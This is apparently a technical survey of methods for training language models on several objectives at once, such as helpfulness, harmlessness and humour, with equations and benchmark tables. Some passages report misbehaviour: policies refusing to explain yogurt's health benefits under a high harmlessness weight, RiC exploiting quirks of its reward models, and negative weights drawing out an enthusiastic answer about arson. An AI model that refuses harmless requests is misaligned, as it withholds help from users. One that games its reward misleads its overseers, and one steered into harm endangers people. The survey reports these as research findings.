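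Li and colleagues tested MoPLEx with Qwen-3-0.6B on UltraFeedback, which ranks four answers per prompt separately on helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. They hid which criterion each ranking followed. MoPLEx assigned 70.9% of the rankings to the right criterion, while three methods that fit mixtures of Bradley-Terry models got about 27% right, close to the 25% expected from guessing. MoPLEx also ordered 75.0% of pairs correctly, compared with 58.2% for DPO, 63.3% for LiPO and at most 60.6% for the Bradley-Terry mixtures.

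Most of the improvement comes from using a mixture of Plackett-Luce models, and less comes from the rankings and the generated answers. In separate tests, replacing the mixture with a single model lowered accuracy to 65.5%, replacing rankings with pairs lowered it to 71.6%, and removing the generated answers lowered it to 70.7%. The last two drops are only slightly larger than the variation between training runs.

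Li and colleagues prove that the longer lists make the groups identifiable, but the proof assumes that the rankings of all the answers, including the generated ones, follow the mixture. Nobody judges the generated answers, and MoPLEx puts them last for every group. In a check with trained ranking models, 81% of them did score below the existing answers. But placing them last for every group adds no information about how the groups differ. Human rankings of eight answers would be better evidence than rankings of four with generated answers at the bottom.

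### The cost of longer lists

Ranking four answers gives the order of six pairs after reading four texts, while comparing the six pairs separately requires reading twelve. Ranking may save little judging, though, since sorting four answers can take five comparisons. Errors also accumulate as the list gets longer. If annotators get 22% of comparisons wrong, as their agreement on open-ended tasks suggests, and the errors are independent, all four neighbouring pairs in a list of five are in the right order only 37% of the time.

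Tang and Feng's results also favour short rankings. With five answers on Llama, the raw AlpacaEval win rate was 51.2% when the Mallows model learned only the favourite, 53.0% with the top two, 52.6% with the top three and 51.1% with the top four (a full ranking). The standard error is about 1.7 points, so these differences may be due to chance, but they show no benefit from a full ranking. Learning only the favourite of three answers gave 50.5%, compared with 48.7% for pairs. Training took 2.3 hours with pairs and 3.5 hours with five answers.

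Asking human annotators to pick their favourite of three answers is an easy way to start, because they read only one more answer than in a comparison of two and don't have to rank the other two. But this reveals hidden groups only under the assumptions about features, and other changes to the questions can also help. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that anonymous choices between two answers cannot distinguish several kinds of disagreement, however good the estimator. Repeating a question to the same annotator and letting annotators decline to choose each reveal information that forced choices hide, and doing both reveals more than either alone.

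## How are several objectives combined in training?

Instead of a separate reward for each group of people, a developer can use a separate reward for each quality. Every answer then has a reward vector, for example

r(x,y) = (helpfulness, harmlessness, brevity).

A policy's result is also a vector of its average rewards on each objective. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition that a solution is Pareto-optimal if no other solution is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of results from all Pareto-optimal solutions.

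Pareto-optimality rules out very little. A chatbot that refuses every request can be Pareto-optimal if no other policy is as harmless, and so can one that answers every request in full. Someone still has to choose a point on the Pareto front, and training methods differ in how the developer expresses that choice.

### The weighted sum

The simplest method is scalarisation with a weighted sum, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, in which the developer sets the weights. Ordinary RLHF can maximise this sum like any other reward. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) points out that if all the weights are positive, the best policy is always Pareto-optimal, because improving one objective without worsening another would raise the sum. Each choice of weights needs its own training run.

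A common objection to weighted sums is that some good compromises never get the highest sum, whatever the weights. Suppose a user asks how to open a locked car without the key. Full instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, a refusal scores 0 and 1, and general advice with a suggestion to call a locksmith scores 0.45 on both. If helpfulness has weight w and harmlessness 1 − w, the weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.45. The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so no weights select the advice.

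But a policy that gives the instructions half the time and refuses half the time averages (0.5, 0.5), which is better than the advice on both objectives. In general, mixing two policies can produce any average between theirs, so the set of achievable averages is convex, and every point on its Pareto front maximises some weighted sum. A compromise is never chosen under any weighting only when some mixture of other answers does at least as well on average on every objective. If the advice scored (0.55, 0.55), it would have the highest weighted sum for any w between 0.45 and 0.55.

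Each user receives either full instructions or a refusal, which the averages don't show. That may be fine for a trade-off between humour and brevity, where a user who gets a long joke today gets a short answer tomorrow. But when a single answer can do lasting harm, the average is a poor guide, because refusing one person doesn't undo the instructions given to a thief.

The mixture is also fragile. With equal weights and no KL penalty, the instructions and the refusal tie, so a policy that always gives the instructions scores as well as an even mixture. A KL penalty breaks the tie. If the reference policy gives all three answers equally often, a policy trained with equal weights gives the advice 32% of the time at τ = 1, 23% at τ = 0.1 and 0.3% at τ = 0.01. At τ = 0.01, raising the weight of helpfulness from 0.50 to 0.55 makes the instructions about 22,000 times as likely as the refusal.

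A developer who wants the advice can instead reward each answer with the lower of its two scores, which gives the advice 0.45 and both the instructions and the refusal 0. Another option is to keep the equally weighted sum but take the square root of every score first. This preserves the order of the answers on each objective but raises both of the advice's scores to 0.67, so the advice has the highest sum. Whether a weighted sum favors a compromise therefore depends on how the reward models space their scores, and developers seldom choose that spacing deliberately.

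In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue against weighted sums using two artificial problems in which prompts x and answers y are numbers between 0 and 1. They report that DPO trained on labels from a weighted sum misses large parts of the Pareto front. In one problem, a single choice of weights reaches only one point on the front, but varying the weights covers all of it. The parts of the rewards that depend on y are √y − y and −y², so any weighted sum has a single peak, and changing the weights moves that peak through every sensible compromise, from y = 0 to y = 1/4. In the other problem, the rewards are (x + y)² and log((1 + x)/(1 + y)), and every weighted sum is largest at y = 0 or y = 1. Mixing these two extremes gives better averages than any answer in between.

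### A limit in place of a weight

Weights are hard to choose because nobody knows in advance what behaviour a given weight will produce. Constrained training instead lets the developer set a required level for one objective and maximise another. The best-known early example is *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023), which trains a model to be helpful while limiting harm.

The method starts by having annotators mark each answer as safe or harmful. An answer is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violation. Annotators then rank the answers twice, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. The rankings should differ when the two goals conflict. For example, if a user asks how to become a serial killer, an answer that complies is more helpful, but a refusal is more harmless. Annotators agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and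 66.5% of safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they had to give one overall preference.

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model R. The harmlessness data train a cost model C, with the loss

−log σ(C(y_w) − C(y_l)) − log σ(s_w C(y_w)) − log σ(s_l C(y_l)),

where y_w is the more harmful answer of the pair and s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. It fixes only differences between costs, so on its own it could not support a limit. The other two terms push harmful answers above zero and safe ones below it, which gives zero a meaning.

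Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce this, so they limited the average cost instead:

maximise E[R(x,y)] subject to E[C(x,y)] ≤ c.

They set c themselves, at 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. To solve the problem, they introduced a Lagrange multiplier λ, a price on cost that changes during training:

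1. The policy takes a step towards a higher R − λC, with the usual KL penalty.
2. A moving average of recent costs shows how far the policy is above or below the limit.
3. The multiplier is updated by log λ_new = log λ + αλ(average cost − c), where α is a small step size.

In the first round, λ starts at 1 and α is 0.01. If the average cost is 5 points above the limit, one update raises λ to 1.05. λ keeps rising until the average cost falls below the limit, then shrinks, so helpfulness counts for more.

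At any point in training, R − λC is a weighted sum. With a KL penalty, the constrained problem has the same solution as a weighted sum with the right fixed λ. The constraint therefore makes no new policies available, but the developer doesn't have to choose the weight because training finds it. The constraint doesn't make the locksmith advice the best choice either. If harmlessness must average at least 0.45, the best policy gives the instructions 55% of the time and refuses 45% of the time. Only a limit on each answer would rule out the instructions.

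Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B in three rounds. The share of answers to their test prompts that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. In human comparisons, the final model also gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness. These gains can't be attributed to the constraint alone, because each round used new preference data and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers.

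A more direct test compared the first round of Safe RLHF with training on R − νC for seven fixed values of ν from 0.01 to 100. GPT-4 compared the resulting models with Alpaca-7B. High and low values of ν improved one objective but worsened the other, and the middle values of 1 and 2 still did worse than Safe RLHF. In theory, some fixed value should match Safe RLHF, so either the right value lies between those tested or changing the multiplier during training makes training work better.

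The limit's effectiveness also depends on the accuracy of the cost model. In the first round, the model correctly classified 96% of test answers as safe or harmful, but in later rounds only about 85%. A policy can satisfy the limit while producing harmful answers that the cost model misses.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that replace the limit on average cost. HC-RLHF requires a safety guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

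### Limits on win rates

Agnihotri and colleagues' own method, MOPO, also maximises one objective subject to limits on the others, but uses win rates in place of learned rewards and costs. Let W_k(y) be the probability that a judge prefers y, on objective k, to an answer drawn from the policy that produced the data. MOPO then solves

maximise E[W₁(y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[W_k(y)] ≥ b_k for every other objective k.

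A limit of b_k = 0.5 means that, on objective k, the trained policy must win at least half of its comparisons with the answers in the data. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, a win rate needs no extra labels to fix its zero point.

The solution has the same form as in ordinary RLHF:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp((W₁(y) + Σ_k λ_k W_k(y))/τ).

Each λ_k rises while the policy falls short on objective k. The exponent is again a weighted sum, and W_k(y) is again one score per answer, so MOPO still cannot represent a Condorcet cycle, even though it avoids the Bradley-Terry formula.

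MOPO learns from a fixed dataset, so its estimates of the win rates contain errors. To guard against them, it reweights the data towards answers that do badly on the objectives that have limits, keeping the reweighted data within a set distance of the original. It requires the policy to meet the limits even on the reweighted data. The policy learns by imitation, with more weight on the answers favoured by the solution to this constrained problem.

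In practice, suitable values of b_k are unknown. MOPO therefore resets them at regular intervals to a fraction of the current policy's win rates, and replaces π_ref with a recent version of the policy. If the developer sets the fraction to 0.9, a policy that wins 60% on harmlessness must win at least 54% until the next reset. If it falls to 54%, the next limit is about 49%. Resetting b_k this way prevents sudden losses but allows slow decline, so a developer who needs a firm minimum has to keep b_k fixed.

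Agnihotri and colleagues tested MOPO on models from phi-1.5, with 1.3 billion parameters, to Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows average helpfulness and harmlessness on prompts from HH-RLHF, as normalised scores from public reward models:

| Method | phi-1.5 | Mistral-7B | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs where both objectives agree | 0.22, 0.19 | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.34, 0.38 | 0.31, 0.30 |
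| MODPO | 0.21, 0.20 | 0.41, 0.39 | 0.35, 0.33 | 0.32, 0.33 |
| RiC | 0.23, 0.21 | 0.44, 0.41 | 0.43, 0.46 | 0.41, 0.47 |
| PARM | 0.28, 0.24 | 0.48, 0.47 | 0.45, 0.48 | 0.40, 0.42 |
| MOPO | 0.29, 0.26 | 0.45, 0.47 | 0.53, 0.51 | 0.48, 0.46 |

With RiC and PARM, a user can adjust the trade-off between objectives after training. MOPO clearly outperforms both only on Zephyr. Elsewhere, its lead over the better of the two is small or absent, given standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.05 across five runs. No human raters checked the results.

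The experiment with three objectives also measured how a model scores on objectives left out of its training. Zephyr trained with RLHF on helpfulness alone scored 0.76 on helpfulness, −0.42 on humour and −0.23 on harmlessness. On the same objectives, MOPO scored 0.39, 0.22 and 0.17, and PARM scored 0.31, 0.17 and 0.23, so MOPO was better on helpfulness and humour and PARM was better on harmlessness.

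### Several objectives in a DPO loss

MODPO, the multi-objective version of DPO from 2023, brings a weighted sum into DPO without reinforcement learning. For two objectives, the optimal policy for the reward w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ satisfies

w₁r₁(x,y) + w₂r₂(x,y) = s(y) + τ log Z(x), where s(y) is the DPO score, τ log(π/π_ref).

Solving for r₁ and inserting it into the Bradley-Terry formula for comparisons on the first objective gives the loss

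−log σ((1/w₁) · [s(y_w) − s(y_l) − w₂(r₂(x,y_w) − r₂(x,y_l))]).

The last term is a margin. Suppose both weights are 0.5 and the more helpful answer is 2 points worse on harmlessness. The margin is then −1, so the loss treats the pair as tied when the policy scores the more helpful answer 1 point lower. If judges prefer that answer for its helpfulness with 88% probability, which corresponds to a 2-point lead in helpfulness, the two objectives cancel and the average loss is lowest when the policy scores both answers equally.

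MODPO needs comparisons for one objective and a trained reward model for each of the others. The developer chooses the weights before training and must train a new policy to change them.

A simpler approach, which Xie and colleagues describe and build on, labels each pair separately for every objective and minimises the weighted sum of the DPO losses. This differs from DPO on a weighted sum of rewards because a label records which answer is better but not by how much. Suppose one answer scores 0.1 points higher on helpfulness, which has weight 0.7, and the other scores 5 points higher on harmlessness, which has weight 0.3. The weighted reward is 1.43 points higher for the more harmless answer. But the weighted sum of the DPO losses is lowest when the policy scores the more helpful answer 0.85 higher, whatever the sizes of the two gaps, so a slight gain in helpfulness can outweigh a serious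 harm.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed weights treat a request for a poem and a question about medicine alike. ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, changes the weights from prompt to prompt. It scores each answer on a list of named attributes, and a small network called a gate reads the prompt and outputs a weight for each attribute:

r(x,y) = Σ_k g_k(x) · r_k(x,y).

The gate learns these weights from pairwise preferences, so labellers set them indirectly, as they do in an ordinary reward model. But a developer can see whether an answer scored well because it was correct or merely because it was long. The result is still one number, however, and the weights are the same for every answer to a prompt. ArmoRM therefore cannot represent the student whose choices among three emails form a cycle, with a different pair of qualities deciding each comparison.

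### Adding rewards in group-relative training

Adding several rewards together creates a further problem in GRPO, which compares the answers in a sampled group. Suppose there are two objectives, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and a group of two answers. If the answers' total rewards are 0 and 1, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1 and +1. Totals of 0 and 2 also give −1 and +1, so the update is equally strong whether the better answer meets one objective or both.

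In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose normalising each reward separately before adding them. If the better answer meets one more requirement than the other, its advantage is +1; if it meets two more, its advantages add up to +2. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch so that their size doesn't grow with the number of objectives.

Separate normalisation also helps when rewards have different ranges. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents for caregivers, notes that the most variable rewards dominate the normalised sum. In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment, the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so correctness could easily outweigh format.

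Some ties, however, lose no information. *BalCapRL* (2026), on image captioning, proves that adding rewards first makes all answers with the same total look identical. A developer who wants to maximise the total should treat them as identical. GDPO separates some of them because it divides each reward by its standard deviation, which gives more weight to rewards that vary less. Suppose one of four answers meets only requirement P, two meet only requirement Q, and one meets neither. The first three answers have the same total, but GDPO gives the answer that meets P an advantage of 0.73 and the answers that meet Q 0.42, because meeting P is rarer. The effective weights therefore depend on the group of answers as well as on the weights the developer sets.

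GDPO cannot separate some ties. Suppose three answers have rewards (1, 1, 0) on one objective and (0, 0, 1) on the other. With equal weights, the normalised rewards cancel exactly and all three advantages are zero, contrary to Liu and colleagues' claim that they are non-zero.

In the tool-calling experiment, averaged over five runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached an average accuracy of 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. The share of answers in the correct format was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would also distinguish totals of 1 and 2, but models trained that way never produced the correct format.

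For mathematics, one reward checked the result and the other checked that the answer had at most 4,000 tokens. These are the results on AIME, a set of difficult competition problems:

| Starting model | Accuracy before training | GRPO | GDPO | Too long before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
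| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both objectives here, but accuracy stayed below that of the starting models. Across all five mathematics benchmarks and three models, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 cases, and had higher accuracy in 10 and equal accuracy in one. The rewards in these experiments come from rules and tests, so although the experiments show how to combine rewards, they don't show whether GDPO would balance helpfulness and harmlessness as human judges want.

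*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO still merges the objectives before each update, so conflicting objectives can still interfere. Rewards can also reach their maximum at different times. *SAW* (2026) reports that correctness levelled off quickly in the tool-calling task while format continued to change, and proposes weights that vary during training.

Changing the weights may have little effect when one objective is much easier than another. In the mathematics task, both methods learned to keep answers short within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first. Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the share of overlong answers, but lowering it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

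Making the length reward conditional on a correct result worked better. Under the plain sum, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both get 1 point. Under the conditional rule, the wrong answer gets 0, the long correct one gets 1 and a short correct one gets 2. Switching GDPO to this rule raised DeepSeek-R1-7B's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, compared with 55.4% for the starting model, but also raised the share of answers that were too long from 0.2% to 12.3%. Like taking the lower of two scores in the locked car example, the rule combines the objectives within each answer, so a wrong answer no longer earns points for being short.

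## Can one model offer many trade-offs between objectives?

A total weight of 1 can be divided among three objectives in 66 ways, using steps of 0.1. If each weighting needs its own training run, a developer who wants to offer all of them must train 66 models. Lee and colleagues found that training a separate Llama-2-7B policy for each of 11 weightings of two objectives took 102 hours on an A100 GPU, or about 9 hours per policy. At that rate, 66 policies would take about 600 hours.

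Methods that need less compute train one model per objective and combine the results, or train a single model that takes the weights as an input. Below, "weights" means how much each objective counts, and "parameters" means the numbers inside a neural network.

### Combining the models' predictions

Suppose a developer has trained one policy πᵢ for each reward rᵢ, all with the same reference policy and the same τ. If training succeeded, each πᵢ is proportional to π_ref · exp(rᵢ/τ). Raising each policy to the power of its weight and multiplying the results gives

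∏ᵢ πᵢ(y | x)^(wᵢ) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ(x,y)/τ),

because the weights add up to one. The right-hand side is the optimal policy for the weighted sum of the rewards. A weighted geometric mean of the separate policies therefore equals the policy that training on the weighted sum would have produced.

In the locked-car example, τ is 0.1 and the reference policy gives the instructions, the refusal and the locksmith advice equally often. The policy trained only on helpfulness almost always gives the instructions, and the one trained only on harmlessness almost always refuses. Each gives the advice 0.4% of the time. Their equally weighted geometric mean gives the advice 23% of the time, exactly as a policy trained on the equally weighted sum of the two rewards does, because a geometric mean favours answers that neither policy makes extremely unlikely. Averaging the two policies' probabilities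 would leave the advice at 0.4%.

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the formula one token at a time. At each step, the method picks the token with the highest weighted geometric mean of the models' probabilities. This is an approximation because the formula holds for whole answers. Suppose both policies usually start with "You", but one continues with instructions and the other with a refusal. The geometric mean over whole answers gives little probability to any answer that starts this way. The token-by-token method still picks "You", and then has to choose between two continuations that are each very unlikely under one of the policies.

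Errors in the separate policies also carry over to the combined policy. Shi and colleagues prove that if every log-probability is within L of its optimal value, the combined policy falls short of the optimum by at most 2e^C · L, where C limits how far the policies have moved from the reference. With L = 0.1, this bound is 0.54 for C = 1 but 30 for C = 5, so the guarantee is very weak after heavy training.

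On Llama-2-7B, with helpfulness, harmlessness and humour as objectives, the method came close to separate training for each weighting, though it did worse at balancing harmlessness with humour. Another test combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter general models. With weights of 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15, the combination scored 45.1 on a coding test, compared with 41.7 for the coding model alone. With equal weights it scored 22.0, lower than any of the three models on its own. The coding model had been trained on examples rather than with a reward, so the formula's assumptions didn't hold exactly.

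The weights can be negative as long as they add up to one. Giving helpfulness a weight of 5 and harmlessness a weight of −4 lowered the harmlessness score from −8.3 to −14.9, and the model gave an enthusiastic answer to a question about arson. A policy trained to avoid harm thus contains enough information to produce it, and a developer who lets users set the weights has to restrict their range.

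The same formula can adjust the KL penalty after training. Raising the reference policy to the power 1 − λ and the trained policy to the power λ, then combining them, gives the optimal policy for a penalty of τ/λ. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) uses this to try different penalties without retraining. It notes that running two models doubles the time and memory needed for each answer, and that combining their parameters takes less of both.

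### Averaging the models' parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train one model per reward and then take a weighted average of the models' parameters, θ = Σᵢ wᵢθᵢ. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than any of the originals, and changing the weights wᵢ only requires a new average.

Averaging the parameters of two neural networks need not produce a working network, because the two can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, and averaging then mixes unrelated units. Rame and colleagues avoid this by starting all training from the same pretrained model. If fine-tuning changes the parameters only a little, the network's output changes almost in proportion, so averaging the parameters has nearly the same effect as averaging the predictions. When the models differ only in a final linear layer, averaging the parameters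 gives exactly the normalized geometric mean of their output distributions.

The method relies on the hypothesis that, for every reward R_k,

R_k(Σᵢ wᵢθᵢ) ≥ Σᵢ wᵢR_k(θᵢ).

The right-hand side is the average reward from picking one of the models at random for each prompt, with the weights as probabilities. If the averaged model scored lower than this, it would be better to pick a model at random. Rame and colleagues found that the hypothesis held in their experiments on text, images and simulated walking, but it fails for networks trained from scratch.

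Shi and colleagues prove that averaging parameters can fail even when the models share a starting point. Their simplest example uses the attention layers of a language model, which multiply two matrices. Reversing the sign of both matrices leaves the product unchanged, but averaging a matrix with its negative gives zero, so two models that behave identically can have an average that doesn't work at all. Fine-tuning is unlikely to flip signs like this, but averaging also did worse in their experiments. In a test with three equally weighted objectives, combining the models' predictions achieved 12.8% more reward overall than averaging their parameters. With weights of 5 and −4, the averaged model just repeated one word.

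### Measuring a set of trade-offs

To compare methods that offer many trade-offs, researchers usually plot the average rewards for each weighting and calculate the hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the total area covered by rectangles that each have one corner at a fixed reference point and the opposite corner at a plotted result.

Suppose one method offers results of (3, 2) and (2, 3), and the reference point is (0, 0). The two rectangles each have an area of 6 and overlap in an area of 4, so the hypervolume is 6 + 6 − 4 = 8. A second method offers the more extreme results (4, 1) and (1, 4), and its hypervolume is 4 + 4 − 1 = 7. Moving the reference point to (−1, −1) raises the first hypervolume to 15 and the second to 16. The ranking reverses, although neither method's results have changed, because extreme results add more to the hypervolume when the reference point is further away.

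A percentage gain in hypervolume therefore has no fixed meaning. Lee and colleagues place the reference point slightly below the worst result of any method on each objective, so adding a method with a worse result changes every method's hypervolume. Rame and colleagues measure the area between the results and an ideal point, so a smaller area is better. For news summaries, the area was 0.367 with averaged parameters and 0.340 with separate training. For summaries of Reddit posts, it was 1.176 and 1.186, so the two methods were about equally good.

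Hypervolume also doesn't measure whether users get the trade-off they asked for. If the first method swapped its two results, its hypervolume would stay at 8, but a user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would get a weighted reward of 2.2 instead of 2.8. To detect such errors, researchers also report the mean inner product, the weighted reward averaged over all the weightings they request.

### One policy that takes the weights as input

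A conditioned policy π(y | x, w) takes the objectives' weights w as input along with the prompt x. The weights vary from prompt to prompt during training, so a single model learns many trade-offs.

Three methods from 2024 differ in how they give the model the user's weights for the objectives. Rewards-in-Context (RiC) fine-tunes a model on answers labelled with their rewards and then asks for target rewards in the prompt, so someone has to know the range of each reward and convert the user's weights into targets. Directional preference alignment puts the weights themselves in the prompt. Panacea adds small trainable matrices to the network's layers and uses the user's weights as scaling factors inside them.

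MO-ODPO, a method from 2025, puts the objective weights in the prompt and runs DPO on new answers from the current policy. It draws the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates numbers that add up to one. For two objectives, the parameters α = (1, 1) make all weightings equally likely, (5, 5) favours balanced ones, and (0.5, 0.5) favours extreme ones. Lee and colleagues found that the best choice depends on the objectives. Of these three settings, (5, 5) gave the best results for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness.

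### Choosing the training weights adversarially

Lee and colleagues' own method, MAESTRO, from October 2026, adjusts the distribution during training. It seeks the policy that maximises

min over α of E[Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ(x,y)], with w drawn from Dirichlet(α).

An adversary looks for the weightings with the lowest rewards, and the policy then trains on them. The prompt starts with a request such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." Each round has four steps:

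1. The policy answers 8 prompts with weights from the current distribution.
2. On each objective, every answer gets a score between 0 and 1 that reflects how its reward compares with the others in the batch. The weighted sum of these scores measures how well the policy served the requested weights.
3. The adversary multiplies each αᵢ by exp(−ηgᵢ), where gᵢ estimates how the expected sum changes with αᵢ and η is a step size. This makes poorly served weightings more likely.
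4. The policy answers 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution, and PPO updates it to raise the weighted reward.

Even a well-trained policy can get a low reward. In the locked car example, the best possible weighted reward is 1 when only helpfulness counts and 0.5 when the weights are equal. Even a perfect policy would therefore score lowest with equal weights, and the adversary would keep choosing those weights for training. Comparing the policy's reward under each weighting with the best possible reward for that weighting would avoid this, but finding the best possible reward requires the separate training runs that the method is meant to replace.

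In practice, MAESTRO matched or beat all three fixed distributions on both pairs of objectives. Lee and colleagues also compared it with other methods on BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful prompts, using Llama-2-7B throughout. The table gives averages over five runs, except for training time:

| Method | Hypervolume, harmless–helpful | Hypervolume, humour–helpful | Lowest weighted reward, harmless–helpful | GPU hours, harmless–helpful |
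|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.29 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 0.41 | at least 18.8 |
| RiC | 6.60 | 4.55 | 0.02 | 20.1 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.32 | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 0.76 | 9.0 |

Bone Soups averages parameters too, but trains each model on a mixture of rewards instead of a single one. MAESTRO also matched or beat the policies trained separately for each weighting. In theory, a policy trained for one weighting should do at least as well on that weighting as a shared policy, so the separate runs had probably not reached their optimum.

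On summaries of Reddit posts, where the objectives were quality and faithfulness, MAESTRO had no clear advantage. Its hypervolume was 1.48, compared with 1.47 for Bone Soups, and two methods had a higher mean inner product. The reward models for these objectives barely conflicted, so there was little trade-off to learn.

MAESTRO's policy seems to have learned to follow stated weights in general. A policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness could also trade humour against helpfulness when the prompt asked for it, covering four to five times the range the model covered before this training.

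### Making answers reveal the requested weights

A conditioned policy can learn to ignore the weights and give similar answers whatever trade-off the user requests. Xie and colleagues address this with MI-EPO, from July 2026, which trains the policy to give answers from which the requested weights can be inferred. It aims to increase the mutual information between answers and weights, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Mutual information is zero if the policy answers the same way for all weights.

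For each prompt, MI-EPO draws two weightings, w⁺ and w⁻, and generates two answers with w⁺ in the prompt. Reward models decide which answer is better on each objective, and the first part of the loss is the weighted sum of the resulting DPO losses. The second part, averaged over both answers, is

−log σ(β_w · [s(y,w⁺) − s(y,w⁻)]), where s(y,w) = log(π(y | x,w)/π_ref(y | x,w)).

It is small when the policy favours the answer more under the weights that produced it than under the other weights. MI-EPO holds s(y,w⁺) fixed in this part, so training only makes the answer less likely under w⁻. This prevents the policy from reinforcing whatever it has just written.

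On its own, the second part would reward meaningless differences, such as a different greeting for each weighting, so the DPO losses have to make the differences match the objectives. The second part also pushes answers apart when w⁺ and w⁻ are almost the same and a good policy would answer both the same way. Xie and colleagues limit its influence by setting β_w to 0.01, a tenth of the corresponding value in the DPO losses.

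They trained Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and harmlessness on 8,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. They also trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 dialogues from HH-RLHF, first with the same two objectives and then with humour as a third. The table shows the hypervolume followed by the mean inner product:

| Method | Alpaca-7B, two objectives | Qwen3-8B, two objectives | Qwen3-8B, three objectives |
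|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 1.19, 0.43 | 0.68, 0.21 | 1.82, 0.01 |
| RiC | 1.13, 0.58 | 0.46, 0.07 | 2.00, 0.15 |
| MO-ODPO | 1.54, 0.82 | 1.68, 0.64 | 3.12, 0.27 |
| MI-EPO | 2.70, 1.01 | 1.98, 0.68 | 5.84, 0.35 |

For Alpaca-7B, MI-EPO also halved the spread of rewards within each weighting compared with MO-ODPO. For Qwen3-8B with two objectives, the improvements were small. The 87% gain in hypervolume with three objectives is equivalent to extending a box by only about 23% in each dimension. Xie and colleagues do not report their reference point or any check with human raters.

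The results for MO-ODPO show how much such comparisons depend on the setup. It was the strongest baseline in Xie and colleagues' experiments, but when Lee and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with it, the model's outputs barely changed with the weights. Xie and colleagues describe MO-ODPO as having a separate DPO loss for each objective, whereas Lee and colleagues say it picks the answer with the higher weighted reward and applies DPO once. Neither paper compares MAESTRO with MI-EPO.

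### Steering a frozen model

Training even one large model may be too expensive. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, leave the large model unchanged and train a smaller one to steer it. An ordinary reward model can't do this well because it learns to score complete answers, whereas steering requires a score for each possible next token. PARM therefore uses an autoregressive reward model, a language model whose log-probabilities serve as token scores. The next token comes from

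π(token) ∝ π_base(token) · π_steer(token | w)^c,

where π_base is the large model, π_steer is the reward model and c sets the strength of the steering.

An earlier method, GenARM, trains a separate reward model for each objective and combines their scores using the weights. With three objectives, four models must run for every token. PARM needs only two, because a single reward model takes the weights as input. PARM adds a product of three matrices, B · W · A, to the reward model's layers. The small middle matrix, W, depends partly on the weights, and B and A are the same for all of them.

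This product is useful because the model can switch between weightings by changing only W. Lin and colleagues also argue that it can express more than the usual product B · A. That is true if B and A are fixed, but for any single weighting, ordinary training could have learned the matrix W · A directly. They report that PARM follows the requested weights more closely than GenARM with less computation, and that a PARM with 7 billion parameters can steer a model with 65 billion. According to Xie and colleagues, UniARM (2026) also uses one autoregressive reward model for all objectives.

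### What does a dial give the user?

All these methods let users trade one objective against another, but someone still has to know which weights to use. Few people can say whether harmlessness should have a weight of 70% or 80%. Rame and colleagues suggest trying several weightings on sample prompts and choosing the best. Preference Orchestrator (2025) predicts the weights from the prompt, and RMOD (2026) assumes the least favourable weights at each step of decoding. A user-conditioned reward instead infers a person's preferences from their past choices.

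Users can also trade off only what the reward models measure. When Lee and colleagues gave harmlessness a high weight on HH-RLHF, the policies refused to explain the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but a different harmlessness model gave them low ones. When they rescored all the answers with reward models not used in training, MAESTRO stayed ahead and RiC fell far behind. RiC had apparently learned the quirks of its reward models, so users who gave helpfulness more weight got less help than the original scores suggested.

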